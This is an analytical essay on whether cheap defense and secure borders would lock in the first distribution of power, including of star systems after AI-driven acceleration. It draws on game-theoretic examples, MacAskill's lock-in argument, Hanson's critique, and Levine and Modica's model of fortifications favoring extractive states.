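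Strategy-stealing also assumes that one side's loss is the other's gain. A critic devised a game to show what happens when this is false. Two agents, A and B, want a prize that only one can have. A values winning at 3, a win for B at 2, and the prize's destruction at 0. B also values winning at 3, but values both a win for A and the prize's destruction at 0. On its turn, each agent may wait, concede, or press a button that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of destroying the prize. A moves first, and if both wait, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

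If A waits, B will press the button, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and waiting only 1.5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and conceding is worth 2. So A concedes, and B wins without pressing the button. A could have pressed the same button, but its concern about what might happen put it at a disadvantage. A secure border would not help a country in A's position if both sides depended on what was at risk, such as the climate.

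In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith lists further ways that good values could be a handicap. A decent agent may refuse to lie or to use methods that cause great suffering. It may need to protect fragile human bodies, or spend time reflecting while a less careful rival acts. It may also use resources to make sure that its successors share its values, while the rival doesn't care what its successors want.

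Cheap defense helps with some of these, since it makes fragile bodies much easier to protect. It does little against lies, and it may give a patient society time to reflect without restoring what others claimed in the meantime.

Bad values can be a handicap too, as someone in Carlsmith's audience suggested. A persecuting regime spends money on persecution, and a cruel agent may have its own rules that it refuses to break. Carlsmith conceded that it was slightly unfair to choose, from all possible value systems, the one hardest for good values to beat. Actual competition might never produce that rival.

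### Agents that want only to grow

Carlsmith worries most about the rivals he calls locusts, which value growth and power for their own sake and won't agree to end a race. Even an agent that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would gladly agree, because it needs resources left over to make them.

His remedy is to limit competition, for instance by forbidding anyone to create locusts or restricting how fast anyone can expand into space. This frightens him too, because whoever enforced such limits could become a tyrant or stop all change. He still concludes that the best futures would probably need much of this control, at least over locusts.

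A commenter on the published transcript thought this overstated the danger. They put the chance that defense will dominate in space at about 80 percent, and estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20 percent of the future's expected value. Distances in space are vast, so whoever reaches some resources first could protect them with a small fraction of those resources unless an attacker sent far more. But the commenter acknowledged that the most efficient structures might be too large and slow to dodge an attack, so defending them would mean giving up much of their efficiency.

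The 20 percent figure seems to assume that we lose everything if defense doesn't dominate and lose nothing if it does. The second part is doubtful, because even when defense dominates, locusts can still race to claim what nobody holds yet.

A toy game from a related online discussion illustrates how such a race wastes resources. Two agents each own half of a galaxy, and each can burn part of its half to compete for a second galaxy, which they then divide in proportion to what they burned. If both want to keep resources, each burns a quarter of a galaxy. They split the second galaxy equally and end with three-quarters of a galaxy each, whereas each would have had a whole galaxy if they had agreed not to race.

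If one of them is a locust that burns everything it has, the other agent's best response is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29 percent of the new one. The other agent ends with about 0.59 of a galaxy and the locust with 0.71, so the locust's share rises only from 50 to 55 percent.

Suppose the race repeats for ten new galaxies, one after another, and the other agent responds as well as it can each time. The locust's share levels off at about 62 percent, because the other agent mostly stops racing and nobody can take what it has kept. But the two agents together own only about 1.6 of the original eleven galaxies. They burned the rest in the race, even though defense was perfect throughout.

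This result assumes that burning more resources always wins more territory. Some participants in the same discussion think a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources could send huge numbers of probes at nearly the speed of light, and that burning more would gain very little. The physics offers some support for this view. On a trip of a million light-years, a probe at 99 percent of the speed of light arrives about 10,000 years after a light signal would. Raising its speed to 99.9 percent takes about three and a half times the energy and saves some 9,000 years, less than 1 percent of the travel time. Going to 99.99 percent more than triples the energy again and saves only about 900 years.

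However, those years matter more when defense takes few resources. If the first to arrive can hold a galaxy against everyone who comes later, arriving one year early could secure the whole galaxy. A rival might then sacrifice a lot for a lead that would hardly matter if latecomers could fight for a share.

Defense against seizure is also different from defense against destruction. The commenter put the chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay at around 40 percent. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The commenter did not count it against defense dominance because it wins nobody any resources. That fits the usual definition, but it means that one reckless member could still destroy a perfectly defense-dominant world.

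### When competition produces kindness

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, offered a more hopeful view of competition in a talk in San Diego in December 2025. He was responding to the fear that if enough AI systems compete hard enough, they will lose every value except winning.

His first example is plankton. They compete for the same light and nutrients in a fairly uniform ocean, but no single kind has replaced the rest. When one kind becomes common, other species gain by specializing against it, which gives rarer kinds a chance to spread. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. It is some evidence against the prediction that hard competition makes everyone alike, though we can learn little about kindness from variety among plankton.

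Millidge then argues that human kindness came from competition. People who helped one another formed groups that could beat individuals fighting alone. Affection held the groups together, and anger led people to punish cheats. He thinks liberalism does something similar for large societies by letting people who disagree about religion or politics work together. According to Millidge, liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But Britain conquered Bengal in that period, so we can't infer from their record how well liberal societies compete when conquest is impossible. Carlsmith also doubts that a century or so of liberal success is much evidence about the full range of possible political systems.

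Millidge expects competition to produce cooperative values only under certain conditions. No agent can be so strong that the others together cannot restrain it. Agents must be able to gain from dealing with one another, communicate well, and remember who cheated. They must also have limited foresight, because an agent that could always calculate exactly when cheating pays would not need a rule such as "do not steal", which he regards as a rough summary of many such calculations.

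Cheap defense helps with the first condition. Millidge points out that being more powerful than any one rival is very different from being more powerful than all rivals combined, and strong defenses make it harder to get from the first to the second. But cheap defense weakens two of the pressures he credits with making people kind. A society that can protect itself alone needs allies less, and one that cheats its neighbors no longer has to fear invasion. The neighbors can still refuse to trade with it, but that hurts a trading republic much more than a closed enclave.

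Millidge is also skeptical of slack, the freedom to depart from winning strategies when competition eases. Buterin expects safe islanders to become curious about foreigners. Millidge expects drift, because most changes to something that works make it worse. But by "worse" he mainly means less competitive, and a society could become less competitive but better to live in, for example by giving everyone a shorter working week. Cheap defense makes that choice safer, but it also protects societies that drift toward something worse.

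Governments behind secure borders may be equal enough in power to need one another's cooperation, but a dictator and his prisoners are not. The kind of competition Millidge describes could therefore give the dictator good reason to keep his contracts with foreign companies without giving him any reason to release a prisoner.

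## Why the first distribution of power could last

In the earlier example, a republic that started with 10 percent of the world's wealth needed about 110 years of faster growth to reach half. It might not get that long. Suppose people start settling other star systems after 50 years, when the republic holds 23 percent, and whoever settles a system can keep it forever. The republic's faster growth would then stop mattering while the republic still held a minority of the wealth.

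MacAskill's essay for Forethought gives the fullest version of this worry. He thinks several events could have effects about as lasting as human extinction, and permanent defense dominance is one of them. He is answering the common view that, extinction aside, the effects of anything we do now will fade over millions of years. He isn't confident that any of these events will happen, but he expects the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes differ) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI.

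### From safe borders to permanent owners

His argument about defense has four steps:

1. Much political change has come from conquest.
2. Conquest would stop for good if defense kept a strong advantage all the way to technological maturity, when people have discovered nearly every possible technology, and still had it then.
3. Star systems may be very easy to defend, and they hold nearly all the resources that anyone could own.
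4. So whoever gets the star systems first could keep them indefinitely.

The first distribution of power could last without a world government, since many owners could hold their shares in a stable balance. MacAskill leaves open whether that would be good or bad overall.

He thinks the first allocation could come soon. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary of the essay, he gives a better than one-in-three chance that a runaway acceleration in AI progress will start within ten years. Sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to all the galaxies beyond it, would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours. If the figure is one hour, a group that controlled 1 percent of the Sun's output would need about four days to collect enough energy.

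### Handing out the stars

MacAskill considers three ways of dividing up star systems, one of which is finders-keepers. Under that rule, the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins would stay the most powerful. Star systems could be divided even more unequally than power was at the start, because all the ships would leave from the same place. A group with 49 percent of the world's wealth could end up with no stars if it launched equally fast ships a year after its rival, because it would arrive second everywhere.

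An auction would favor whoever was richest when it was held. If bidders spent in proportion to their wealth, the republic would buy 23 percent of the stars at an auction in year 50 and half of them at one in year 110. Its constitution and growth rate would be the same in both cases.

The third possibility is a principled rule, which could still go badly if people chose the wrong principle. An equal share for every country would give Nauru, with about 12,000 people, as much as India. Equal shares per person sound fairer, but a government that could create digital people cheaply would have reason to create billions of them before people were counted.

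MacAskill doesn't expect later trade or gifts to undo the first allocation of star systems. While technology is still advancing, a small, inventive society can trade its inventions for more systems. At technological maturity, everybody already knows how to make everything, so it would have little to offer except its own stars and what they produce. Both sides could still benefit from swapping systems, but the amount each owns wouldn't change much. Gifts could change the allocation more if the large owners were generous.

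### What counts as lock-in

MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which argues that advanced AI would make extremely stable institutions possible. An event locks in a feature of the world if there was real uncertainty about the feature's long-run outcome before the event, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial chance afterwards.

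Suppose ten groups each have a 10 percent chance of ending up with most of the galaxy. One of them launches its ships first, and its chance rises to 95 percent. By this definition, lock-in happens at launch, although nobody will reach even the nearest star for more than four years.

The philosopher Toby Ord instead calls something locked in when it is almost impossible to change. If a ruler could free his subjects tomorrow but predictably never will, their subjection is locked in under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* but not under Ord's. A drawback of the broader definition, as its proponents acknowledge, is that it covers both a society that rashly fixed on its first idea and one that settled its views after centuries of argument. The difference matters to anyone who hopes that good values will win out.

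Finnveden and his colleagues worry most about global value lock-in, after which the values of all powerful actors come from a much smaller set than before. Defense dominance doesn't produce this by itself. If a thousand groups with different values divide the galaxy and none can conquer another, the division is locked in, but the values remain as varied as before.

A regime can lock in its power in stages. MacAskill describes a government that can keep itself in power for ten years and uses that time to secure the next twenty. It then uses those twenty to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

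The risk of failure in each period also has to fall, because longer periods aren't enough by themselves. Suppose the government has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period. Its chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is 35 percent, and its chance of surviving twenty, or about 10 million years, is 12 percent. If the risk instead starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the government has an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

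A strong border helps a ruler most at the beginning, when the risks are highest. Defenses that will be obsolete in fifty years may be enough if the ruler uses that time to entrench their power. The same process can also preserve values that many people admire. MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have started such a process, if the United States wins the race to build superintelligent AI and uses it to enforce institutions based on the founders' ideals.

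### Walls that failed

For about a thousand years, the land walls of Constantinople held off repeated sieges. In 1453 the Ottomans brought large cannons and took the city in less than two months. Engineers then designed low, thick fortifications that could withstand cannon fire. By the middle of the sixteenth century, defenders in much of Europe had regained the advantage, but Constantinople stayed Ottoman.

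MacAskill accepts that past periods of defense dominance were temporary. But he argues that they ended because somebody invented a better way to attack, and that at technological maturity there would be nothing left to invent. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest.

The balance between attack and defense might stop changing for the reason given in the reply, but we still don't know which side will have the advantage when it does. The advantage could also shift several times before then. If attackers have it for even a few decades, they can redraw borders, and later defenses will protect the new owners, as they did in Constantinople.

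The first premise, about conquest, is true but leaves out a lot. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and little reason to expect an invasion when it broke up in 1991. *AGI and Lock-in* lists several causes of political change besides foreign intervention, including the deaths of leaders, new technologies and rebellion. It cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the succession of new leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But it also cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, suggesting that most dictators lose power for other reasons.

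Secure borders would therefore leave most of the old causes of change in place. MacAskill's argument that permanent ownership would lead to permanent values depends on other developments, such as rulers who never die, children designed to share their parents' beliefs, or AI systems that enforce a constitution. He discusses each separately, and any of them could fail to happen even if borders stay secure.

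### Defending a star system

Beren Millidge has argued that a war between galaxies would strongly favor the defender, an argument Wiblin retold in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours. An attacker in Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its lasers would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so they would miss anything that had moved unpredictably in the meantime. Projectiles could steer, but at 90 percent of the speed of light they would give the defender up to about 250,000 years of warning, and the defender would only have to push them slightly off course. Invasion ships would have to brake, which would make them visible for thousands of years. The main doubt concerns Millidge's assumption that the two sides are equally advanced and the defender is well prepared, with its people living in scattered, moving habitats. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*,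 an anonymous physics review, accepts that his conclusion is probably right but objects that opponents would normally be unequal, so assuming equality decides much of the answer in advance.

MacAskill's premise is about star systems, where the case for a defensive advantage is weaker. Millidge himself thinks attack and defense are much more evenly matched inside a galaxy, because information about a target would be only years or centuries old. A star is also about the easiest target there is, because its position is predictable.

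One writer on space governance still thinks the defender has the advantage, estimating that it could hold a star system with about a fifth of the resources the attacker uses, or perhaps a twentieth. Clouds of debris around the system could absorb the first shots and give some warning. An attacker 100 light-years away would also have to wait two centuries after firing to learn whether it had hit anything, while the defender could start repairs at once.

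These ratios might not protect a small owner. At five to one, a system that devotes all its output to defense can stop an attacker that uses five times as much. But an owner of a hundred similar systems could exceed that with just over 5 percent of its output, or just over 20 percent at twenty to one. The attacker could eventually recover the resources it used, because the war would end while the captured star may shine for billions of years. Small owners would need allies or much better defenses, so those who got the most in the first allocation would be the most secure.

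Settlers would also be much easier to attack in their first years, before they had built defenses. If a rival fleet was only a few years behind, the first lasting owner of a system might be whoever won the fight between them.

### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson criticized the idea of value lock-in in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The version he criticized was mainly about an immortal power that takes over the world and imposes its values forever.

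Hanson argues that immortality is not enough for a takeover. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete. This is a good objection to the scenario in the book, but it doesn't affect the later argument about defense, which predicts a galaxy of well-defended immortals who can't conquer one another.

Hanson also argues that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change a great deal. One reader replied that firms do age, as their founders leave and bureaucracy builds up. If so, they may be poor evidence about minds that don't age. But Hanson's objection still applies to defense dominance, because an owner who is safe from attack for a million years could still change his mind in that time. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes technical ways to prevent such drift,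 but presents this part of its case as less certain than the part about storing information.

Hanson objects to the word "forever" because even a power that ruled Earth's whole civilization would meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years. He is probably right about the word, but a billion years is long enough to meet the definition of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in*. And if defense has the advantage between galaxies, the aliens might not be able to displace that power when they arrived.

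In his book, MacAskill favored limits on competition between cultures and a long period of moral reflection before any irreversible decisions. Hanson's last objection is that, while competition may eventually make values converge, a central power strong enough to regulate it would make them converge much faster. Cheap defense avoids part of this problem because it limits conquest without putting anyone in charge.

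A reader of the Forethought summary asked whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values would fight until natural selection left one winner. They probably would if some could destroy or outgrow others, but neither would happen much with near-perfect defenses, no unclaimed stars and nothing left to invent. Shares of power could still change through gifts, trade or an owner's mistakes, but that is very weak selection compared with anything in the history of life. The objection is much stronger for the period before those conditions hold, which could be long.

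### A frozen world or a fight

Whether freezing the distribution would be bad depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose the value of a world equals the share of its resources that good actors hold, and they currently hold 30 percent. A frozen world is then worth 0.3.

The alternative is a contest for everything. Good actors win it with probability q, and it destroys a fraction L of all resources whoever wins. Its expected value is q(1 − L), so freezing is better when

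0.3 > q(1 − L)

Good actors need at least a 50 percent chance of winning for the contest to be worthwhile if it would destroy 40 percent of everything. If it would destroy more than 70 percent, they would be worse off than under the freeze even if they were certain to win.

A side with 30 percent of the resources would usually have a poor chance of winning a contest. If its chance equals its share, freezing the current distribution is better for it whenever the contest would destroy anything. If chances depend on the square of each side's resources, so that size counts for more, its chance is about 16 percent.

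Under the same rule, good actors who start with 70 percent of the power have an 84 percent chance of winning a war, and they would do better to fight if the war destroyed less than about 17 percent of everything. But anyone who is sure their own side is good, including the contented tyrant, can make the same calculation.

A contest can also be peaceful. Open societies might win people over by argument or attract migrants, which would destroy hardly anything. Then L is close to zero, and good actors gain from the contest whenever their chance of winning is better than 30 percent. Freezing the distribution of power therefore looks much better when the alternative is conquest than when it is peaceful competition.

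The answer changes again if resources in bad hands do harm. Suppose each unit that a bad regime holds is worth −s. The frozen world is then worth 0.3 − 0.7s, and the contest is worth (1 − L)(q − (1 − q)s). The table gives the lowest q, the chance that a good regime wins, at which the contest is at least as good as freezing. In the last column, bad regimes are harmless again, but the frozen world is worth 0.15 more, on the assumption that a mix of values is worth more than the sum of its parts.

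| Fraction destroyed (L) | Bad regimes worth nothing (s = 0) | Some suffering (s = 0.2) | Severe suffering (s = 1) | Mix adds 0.15 (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 33% | 25% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 39% | 17% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 50% | 0% | never |

When suffering is severe, destruction counts in the contest's favor because it leaves the winners less to misuse. When L is 0.6, even a contest that good actors are certain to lose is no worse than the freeze, and any chance of their winning makes it better than the freeze. The frozen world in that column is worth −0.4, which is worse than an empty world, and its value falls below zero once s exceeds about 0.43.

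Acting on this conclusion is dangerous because it requires great confidence that the world is worse than nothing, and because L includes only lost resources, not the suffering the war would cause. Good actors could also try to trade for an improvement. If they gave up a third of their holdings in return for an end to cruelty everywhere else, the frozen world's value would rise from −0.4 to 0.2. Regimes that didn't care much about cruelty might accept. Others might start being cruel to get the same offer, so the good actors would need some way of refusing to reward them.

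A mix of groups with different values could be valuable because they could make trades that benefit both sides. Some groups might care mainly about what happens near the Earth, and others only about the total number of happy lives, wherever they are. If the first group traded distant galaxies for nearby stars, both could get most of what they wanted. Forethought's essay lists the loss of such gains among the harms of a world dictatorship. A mix also offers some protection against mistakes, since the people we call good actors may be wrong about what is good. Both benefits depend on the owners dealing with one another, so a galaxy of sealed enclaves would have neither.

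The example also assumes that whatever the contest destroys is lost for good, but a war that killed everyone might leave the stars for someone else. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilization on Earth. Even if all life on Earth ended, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50 percent. If the newcomers were as good as those they replaced, he suggests, the loss from human extinction might be something like 75 percent smaller than it first appears. In the example, the same discount would cut the loss from 40 percent to 10 and the required chance of winning from 50 percent to 33. Wiblin applies a similar test to human settlement of the galaxy, which is good only if we would do better with it than whoever would otherwise have come later.

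## When strong walls favor extractive rulers

The comparison between a frozen world and a contest was based on the assumption that good actors held 30 percent of the world's resources. How societies defend themselves may affect that figure. A few guards on a very high wall can make a town as hard to capture as one where every household will turn out to fight. But the walled town's rulers need little from its people, whereas the other town's rulers depend on their people's willingness to fight.

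In Levine and Modica's model in *Survival of the Weakest* (2022), the strength of fortifications helps determine what kind of state lasts. Strong fortifications favor extractive states, in which a ruling group takes much of what others produce. Inclusive states, in which producers keep most of what they produce, do better when walls are easy to breach. This result runs against the hope that good defenses help free societies.

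### Two societies and two elites

Two societies each hold one unit of land. If one conquers the other, the result is a hegemony, and if neither does, they have a balance of power.

Each society has a commercial elite, which makes money, and a military elite, which takes some of it. Under extractive institutions, the military elite runs the state and takes 1 from the merchants per unit of land. Under inclusive institutions, the merchants run the state and hand over a smaller amount, τ, between 0 and 1. Peasants have no say in either case. "Inclusive" means only that merchants keep most of what they earn, so a republic of merchants who owned serfs could qualify.

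A conquering state always takes 1 from the merchants it conquers, and the money goes to its own generals. Generals who run an extractive state can therefore double their income, from 1 to 2, by conquering their neighbor. Merchants who run an inclusive state gain nothing from conquest, because they still pay τ at home and their generals keep the plunder. But they lose 1 − τ if another state conquers them.

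This makes inclusive states peaceful almost by assumption. The British merchants who profited from Bengal are a counterexample, and Levine and Modica accept that European elites' incentives changed once overseas empires became lucrative.

The model also includes outsiders of strength η, who can interfere in a region but are hard to attack themselves, such as the English off the coast of Europe or the Mongols north of China. Strong outsiders make it harder to conquer a neighbor and easier to rebel against a hegemon. At Yorktown in 1781, for example, 8,000 French soldiers and a French fleet helped 11,000 Americans defeat the British. Without such interference, each conquest strengthens the winner for the next one. In a chapter for *The Handbook of Historical Economics* (Bisin and Federico, 2021), Levine and Modica estimate that hegemonies prevailed in India, China and Europe for about 37 percent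 of the two millennia before the industrial revolution.

An attack, whether an invasion or a rebellion, succeeds with probability

Π(η) + α × (x_a − [(1 − ϕ) × x_d + ϕ])

Π is a starting chance that depends on the outsiders. The attacker's effort is x_a and the defender's is x_d, each between 0 and 1. α measures how much effort matters, and ϕ measures how effective fortifications are. The expression in square brackets equals the defender's effort when ϕ is 0, but when ϕ is 1 it equals 1 whatever the defender does. Levine and Modica's example is Masada, the mountain fortress where about a thousand Jewish rebels held out against some 15,000 Romans. A garrison two or three times as large would probably have done little better.

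The burden of effort rises with the square of the effort, so each side tries harder the more it stands to gain or lose. The table gives the chances of success using invented values of 0.5 for Π for every kind of attack, 0.4 for α and 0.2 for τ.

| Attack | No walls (ϕ = 0) | Perfect walls (ϕ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| An extractive army invades an inclusive neighbor | 53% | 26% |
| Conquered merchants rebel against an inclusive occupier | 63% | 23% |
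| A conquered military elite rebels against an extractive occupier | 50% | 26% |

Perfect walls halve the inclusive society's risk of invasion, but they also make its people's willingness to fight irrelevant. Without walls, that risk would rise from 53 to 66 percent if the merchants made no effort. Behind perfect walls, it is 26 percent either way.

### Which states last

In the model, serious wars are rare. In most periods the group that could start one finds the cost too high, and it attacks only when an unusual opportunity comes along. Over a very long time, one arrangement will then be in place nearly always, with short interruptions. Levine and Modica prove that it depends on outsiders and walls:

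1. If outsiders are weak, the usual arrangement is an extractive hegemony, however good the walls are.
2. If outsiders are strong and walls are effective, it is a balance of power between extractive states.
3. If outsiders are strong and walls are weak, it is a balance of power between inclusive states, provided that τ is low enough.

An inclusive hegemony never lasts, and neither does a balance between an extractive state and an inclusive one. When the two kinds compete, the extractive state usually wins, mainly because it starts more of the fights. Inclusive states are therefore the weaker kind, and the paper's title refers to the cases where they do last.

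They can last because inclusive empires fall apart easily. Suppose one inclusive state conquers another. The conquered merchants have a lot to gain from rebelling, and the merchants who run the empire get nothing from the province, so they make no effort to keep it. The province soon breaks away, and there are two separate inclusive states again. An extractive empire is harder to leave because its generals would lose half their income if the province broke away.

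Fortifications change this because they protect occupiers who are unwilling to fight, and defenders' motives affect the outcome only when their effort does. In the table, a rebellion against an inclusive occupier is the most likely of the three attacks to succeed when there are no walls and the least likely when the walls are perfect.

Levine and Modica work out exactly how weak the walls must be. Inclusive states outlast extractive ones only if

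(1 − ϕ)² > τ(1 − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

where τ is below one half. (One sentence in the paper has the comparison the wrong way round, but the theorem and its proof agree on this.)

The left side is squared because walls weaken the effect of motivation twice. When ϕ is 0.5, defenders try half as hard as they would without walls, and each bit of effort counts for half as much, so their motivation has a quarter of the effect.

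If τ is 0.2, the right side is 0.16 divided by 0.6, or about 0.27, so 1 − ϕ must be above 0.52 and ϕ below about 0.48. More inclusive states can outlast extractive ones even with stronger walls. The limit on ϕ rises to about 0.77 when τ is 0.05 and falls to about 0.28 when τ is 0.3. Once τ passes about 0.38, inclusive states can't outlast extractive ones even without walls, because the merchants have too little to fight for. Levine and Modica therefore expect half-inclusive states to be rare. When ϕ is 1, the left side is 0, so inclusive states can't outlast extractive ones at any τ above zero.

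One could object that extractive states can also raise armies more cheaply, since they are better at making people pay. Levine and Modica checked this for the case most favorable to inclusive states, where τ and ϕ are both 0. In that case, the inclusive balance survives as long as effort costs an inclusive state less than three times what it costs an extractive one.

### Borders and garrisons

The model uses a single ϕ for how well defenses protect a society from invaders and how well they protect an occupier from the people it has conquered. These could differ. For example, a chain of forts along a mountain frontier can protect a society from invasion but doesn't help it control a conquered city on the other side.

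Levine and Modica don't separate the two, but their payoffs make it possible. Let ϕ_b be the effectiveness of border walls and ϕ_g the effectiveness of the walls around an occupier's garrisons. Repeating their calculation, inclusive states outlast extractive ones if

(1 − τ)(1 − ϕ_g)² > τ(1 − τ) + τ(1 − ϕ_b)²

Setting the two equal restores the original condition. But better border walls now make it easier to meet, because they shrink the last term. An extractive military elite has 1 to lose from an invasion, while the merchants of an inclusive state have only 1 − τ, so walls that replace everyone's effort remove an advantage of the extractive state.

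Better garrison walls make it harder for inclusive states to last. If τ is 0.2 and border walls are perfect, inclusive states last as long as ϕ_g is below about 0.55. If garrison walls are perfect, the left side is 0 and inclusive states never last. So in this version of the model, walls favor extractive states only by helping an occupier hold land it has taken.

Medieval rulers used castles to control conquered land with few people. After 1066 a small number of Normans held England partly by building castles in its towns. Two centuries later Edward I of England conquered north Wales and assigned a garrison of 30 men to the castle at Conwy, so he needed very few people who were willing to help occupy Wales.

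Defense can also become easier without changing how much defenders' effort counts, for example when a sea makes every invasion less likely to succeed by the same amount. In the same calculation, this has no effect on whether extractive or inclusive states last. It only makes hegemonies less common, as strong outsiders do in the original model. On this account, whether secure borders favor extractive or inclusive states depends on how much the defense relies on the people who carry it out.

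### Fifteen stretches of history

Levine and Modica divided the history of India, China and Europe from about 200 BCE to 1839 into 15 periods, each two to six centuries long. For each period, they judged whether outsiders and fortifications were strong or weak, then compared the state the theory predicts with the one they observed. The predicted and observed states matched in 14 of the 15 periods.

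| Outsiders | Fortifications | Predicted state | Periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | Extractive hegemony | Han China and the Roman Empire (both match) |
| Weak | Weak | Extractive hegemony | Mughal India, and China from 1280 to 1839 (both match) |
| Strong | Strong | Extractive balance | Four in India, three in Europe and two in China (all match except Sui and Tang China, a hegemony) |
| Strong | Weak | Inclusive balance | Song China and Renaissance Europe (both match) |

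They measured the fit by assuming that the predicted state appears with some fixed probability and that the outcome is otherwise random. They estimated this probability at 0.91, with a standard error of 0.08. A more cautious method gives a range of 0.60 to 0.99.

The fit is good, but walls explain little of it. A simpler rule, that strong outsiders produce an extractive balance and weak ones an extractive hegemony, would correctly predict the outcome in 12 of the 15 periods. Including fortifications accounts for only two more, Song China and Renaissance Europe, which are the two inclusive cases.

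Levine and Modica also made the judgments themselves. They measured the strength of outsiders by comparing the population of the surrounding lands with the region's, and counted 5.5 percent or less as weak and 5.6 percent or more as strong. They chose this cutoff partly because it "organizes the data well". The distinction is very fine for ancient populations. One of their methods puts Han China at 5.5 percent, and another puts Europe in the year 500 at 5.6. They found no study of Mongolia's premodern population, so one of their series scales it from Japan's.

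They tested how much these choices matter. Under the least favorable reading of the doubtful cases in China and India, the theory gets 12 periods right and the estimate falls to 0.67 (range 0.21 to 0.91).

Song China can reasonably be called inclusive. Between 960 and 1279, local administration passed from military commanders to educated gentlemen. Most civil servants got their posts by examination, and clerks recopied the papers so that examiners couldn't recognize a candidate's handwriting. In the same centuries, the Song and their northern rivals built bombs that could batter walls and gates. For the theory to fit, the rival state had to be inclusive too. Levine and Modica argue that it was, since its nomad rulers elected their leaders.

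The timing in Europe fits Levine and Modica's theory less well. According to a dataset they cite, no European town was a commune, with a charter to govern itself, in the year 1000. By 1200 about 55 percent were, and by 1500 about 65 percent. Most of the growth came before anyone in Europe is known to have described gunpowder, and nearly two centuries before French guns breached the walls of Saint-Sauveur in 1375. So self-government spread through European towns while their walls were still effective. Levine and Modica reply that cannons didn't need to create inclusive rule, only to let it persist. That is consistent with their theory but hard to test with one continent.

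The theory is also explicitly limited to history up to the sixteenth century. After that, Europeans could reach the rest of the world while staying safe at home, and they did not always behave like the outsiders in the model. In the nineteenth century, for example, they fought to preserve China's hegemony. Applying the model to the future therefore means relying on its reasoning about motives, which has hardly been tested against the historical record.

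### Who has to be willing

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski connected armies to inequality in *Military Organization and Society* (1954), arguing that military organization shapes society mainly by determining who can use violence. His best-known measure is the military participation ratio, roughly the share of a society that takes part in fighting. *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2011) defines it as the number of warriors divided by the number of peasants.

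In the history that Andreski surveyed, costlier weapons and training tended to lower this ratio and make warriors richer relative to everyone else. Rowthorn and his colleagues get the same result from a model of family size. Warriors' children cost more than peasants' children because warriors have to train and equip their sons. If warriors earned no more than peasants, they would have too few children to replace themselves. As their numbers fell, each warrior's share of the harvest would grow until he could afford enough children to keep the number of warriors steady.

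Ancient Athens shows the ratio working in the other direction. A warship needed about 170 rowers, most of them too poor to buy armor. A hostile writer of the fifth century BCE conceded that it was fair for the poor to have so much say, since they rowed the fleet. The Swiss militia may have protected voters in a similar way. But the rowers also collected tribute from cities that did not want to pay it. Depending on many willing fighters seems to have led Athens to treat its poorer citizens better, but not outsiders.

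High military participation doesn't always help people at home either. More than 30 million people served in the Soviet armed forces during the Second World War, and Stalin ruled as harshly after it as before. Andreski had a partial explanation. According to Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a summary on a history blog, he thought growing armies tend to put everyone under a single authority. He expected modern armies to combine broad mobilization with strict obedience, which would make society more unequal.

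The number of people who fight is a poor measure of their power unless they can refuse. In Levine and Modica's model, whoever decides how hard to fight also bears the burden of fighting. A conscript bears that burden while someone else decides, and an officer may shoot him if he deserts. A regime that can easily force people to fight can therefore have a weak wall, a huge army and no reason to treat anyone well.

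Strong walls can still depend on willing people. Europe's sixteenth-century fortifications against cannon were very good defenses, but they were long and needed many people to hold them. When a Spanish army besieged the Dutch town of Alkmaar in 1573, townspeople fought beside the soldiers on its half-finished ramparts, and the Spanish gave up after about seven weeks. Those ramparts worked well but had a fairly low ϕ on Levine and Modica's scale.

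Andreski was more hopeful about defense in general. He thought power becomes concentrated where attack has the advantage and dispersed where defense does. That is a claim about how many rulers there are. Levine and Modica's claim is about whom those rulers have to satisfy, and power can be dispersed among a few hundred lords with castles without any of them needing to consult the villagers.

### What automation would replace

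An automated defense could bring ϕ very close to 1. A battery of interceptors that needs only a few dozen operators works equally well for a popular government and a hated one, as long as the operators keep showing up. George Orwell had a similar worry about expensive weapons in 1945. If machines did all the defending, for occupiers as well as at borders, no inclusive state in the model could outlast its extractive rivals.

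However, effort in the model can also mean money and equipment, so a defense that needs few soldiers may still need many other people. Since 2022 Ukraine has relied heavily on drones, some of them partly autonomous, and it loses them in enormous numbers. Keeping up the supply has taken thousands of engineers and small workshops, and donors who paid for drones the state hadn't ordered. If those people had stopped caring, the defense would have weakened within months. Automation of this kind shifts the burden from soldiers to producers, who resemble the merchants in the model, and gives them considerable influence.

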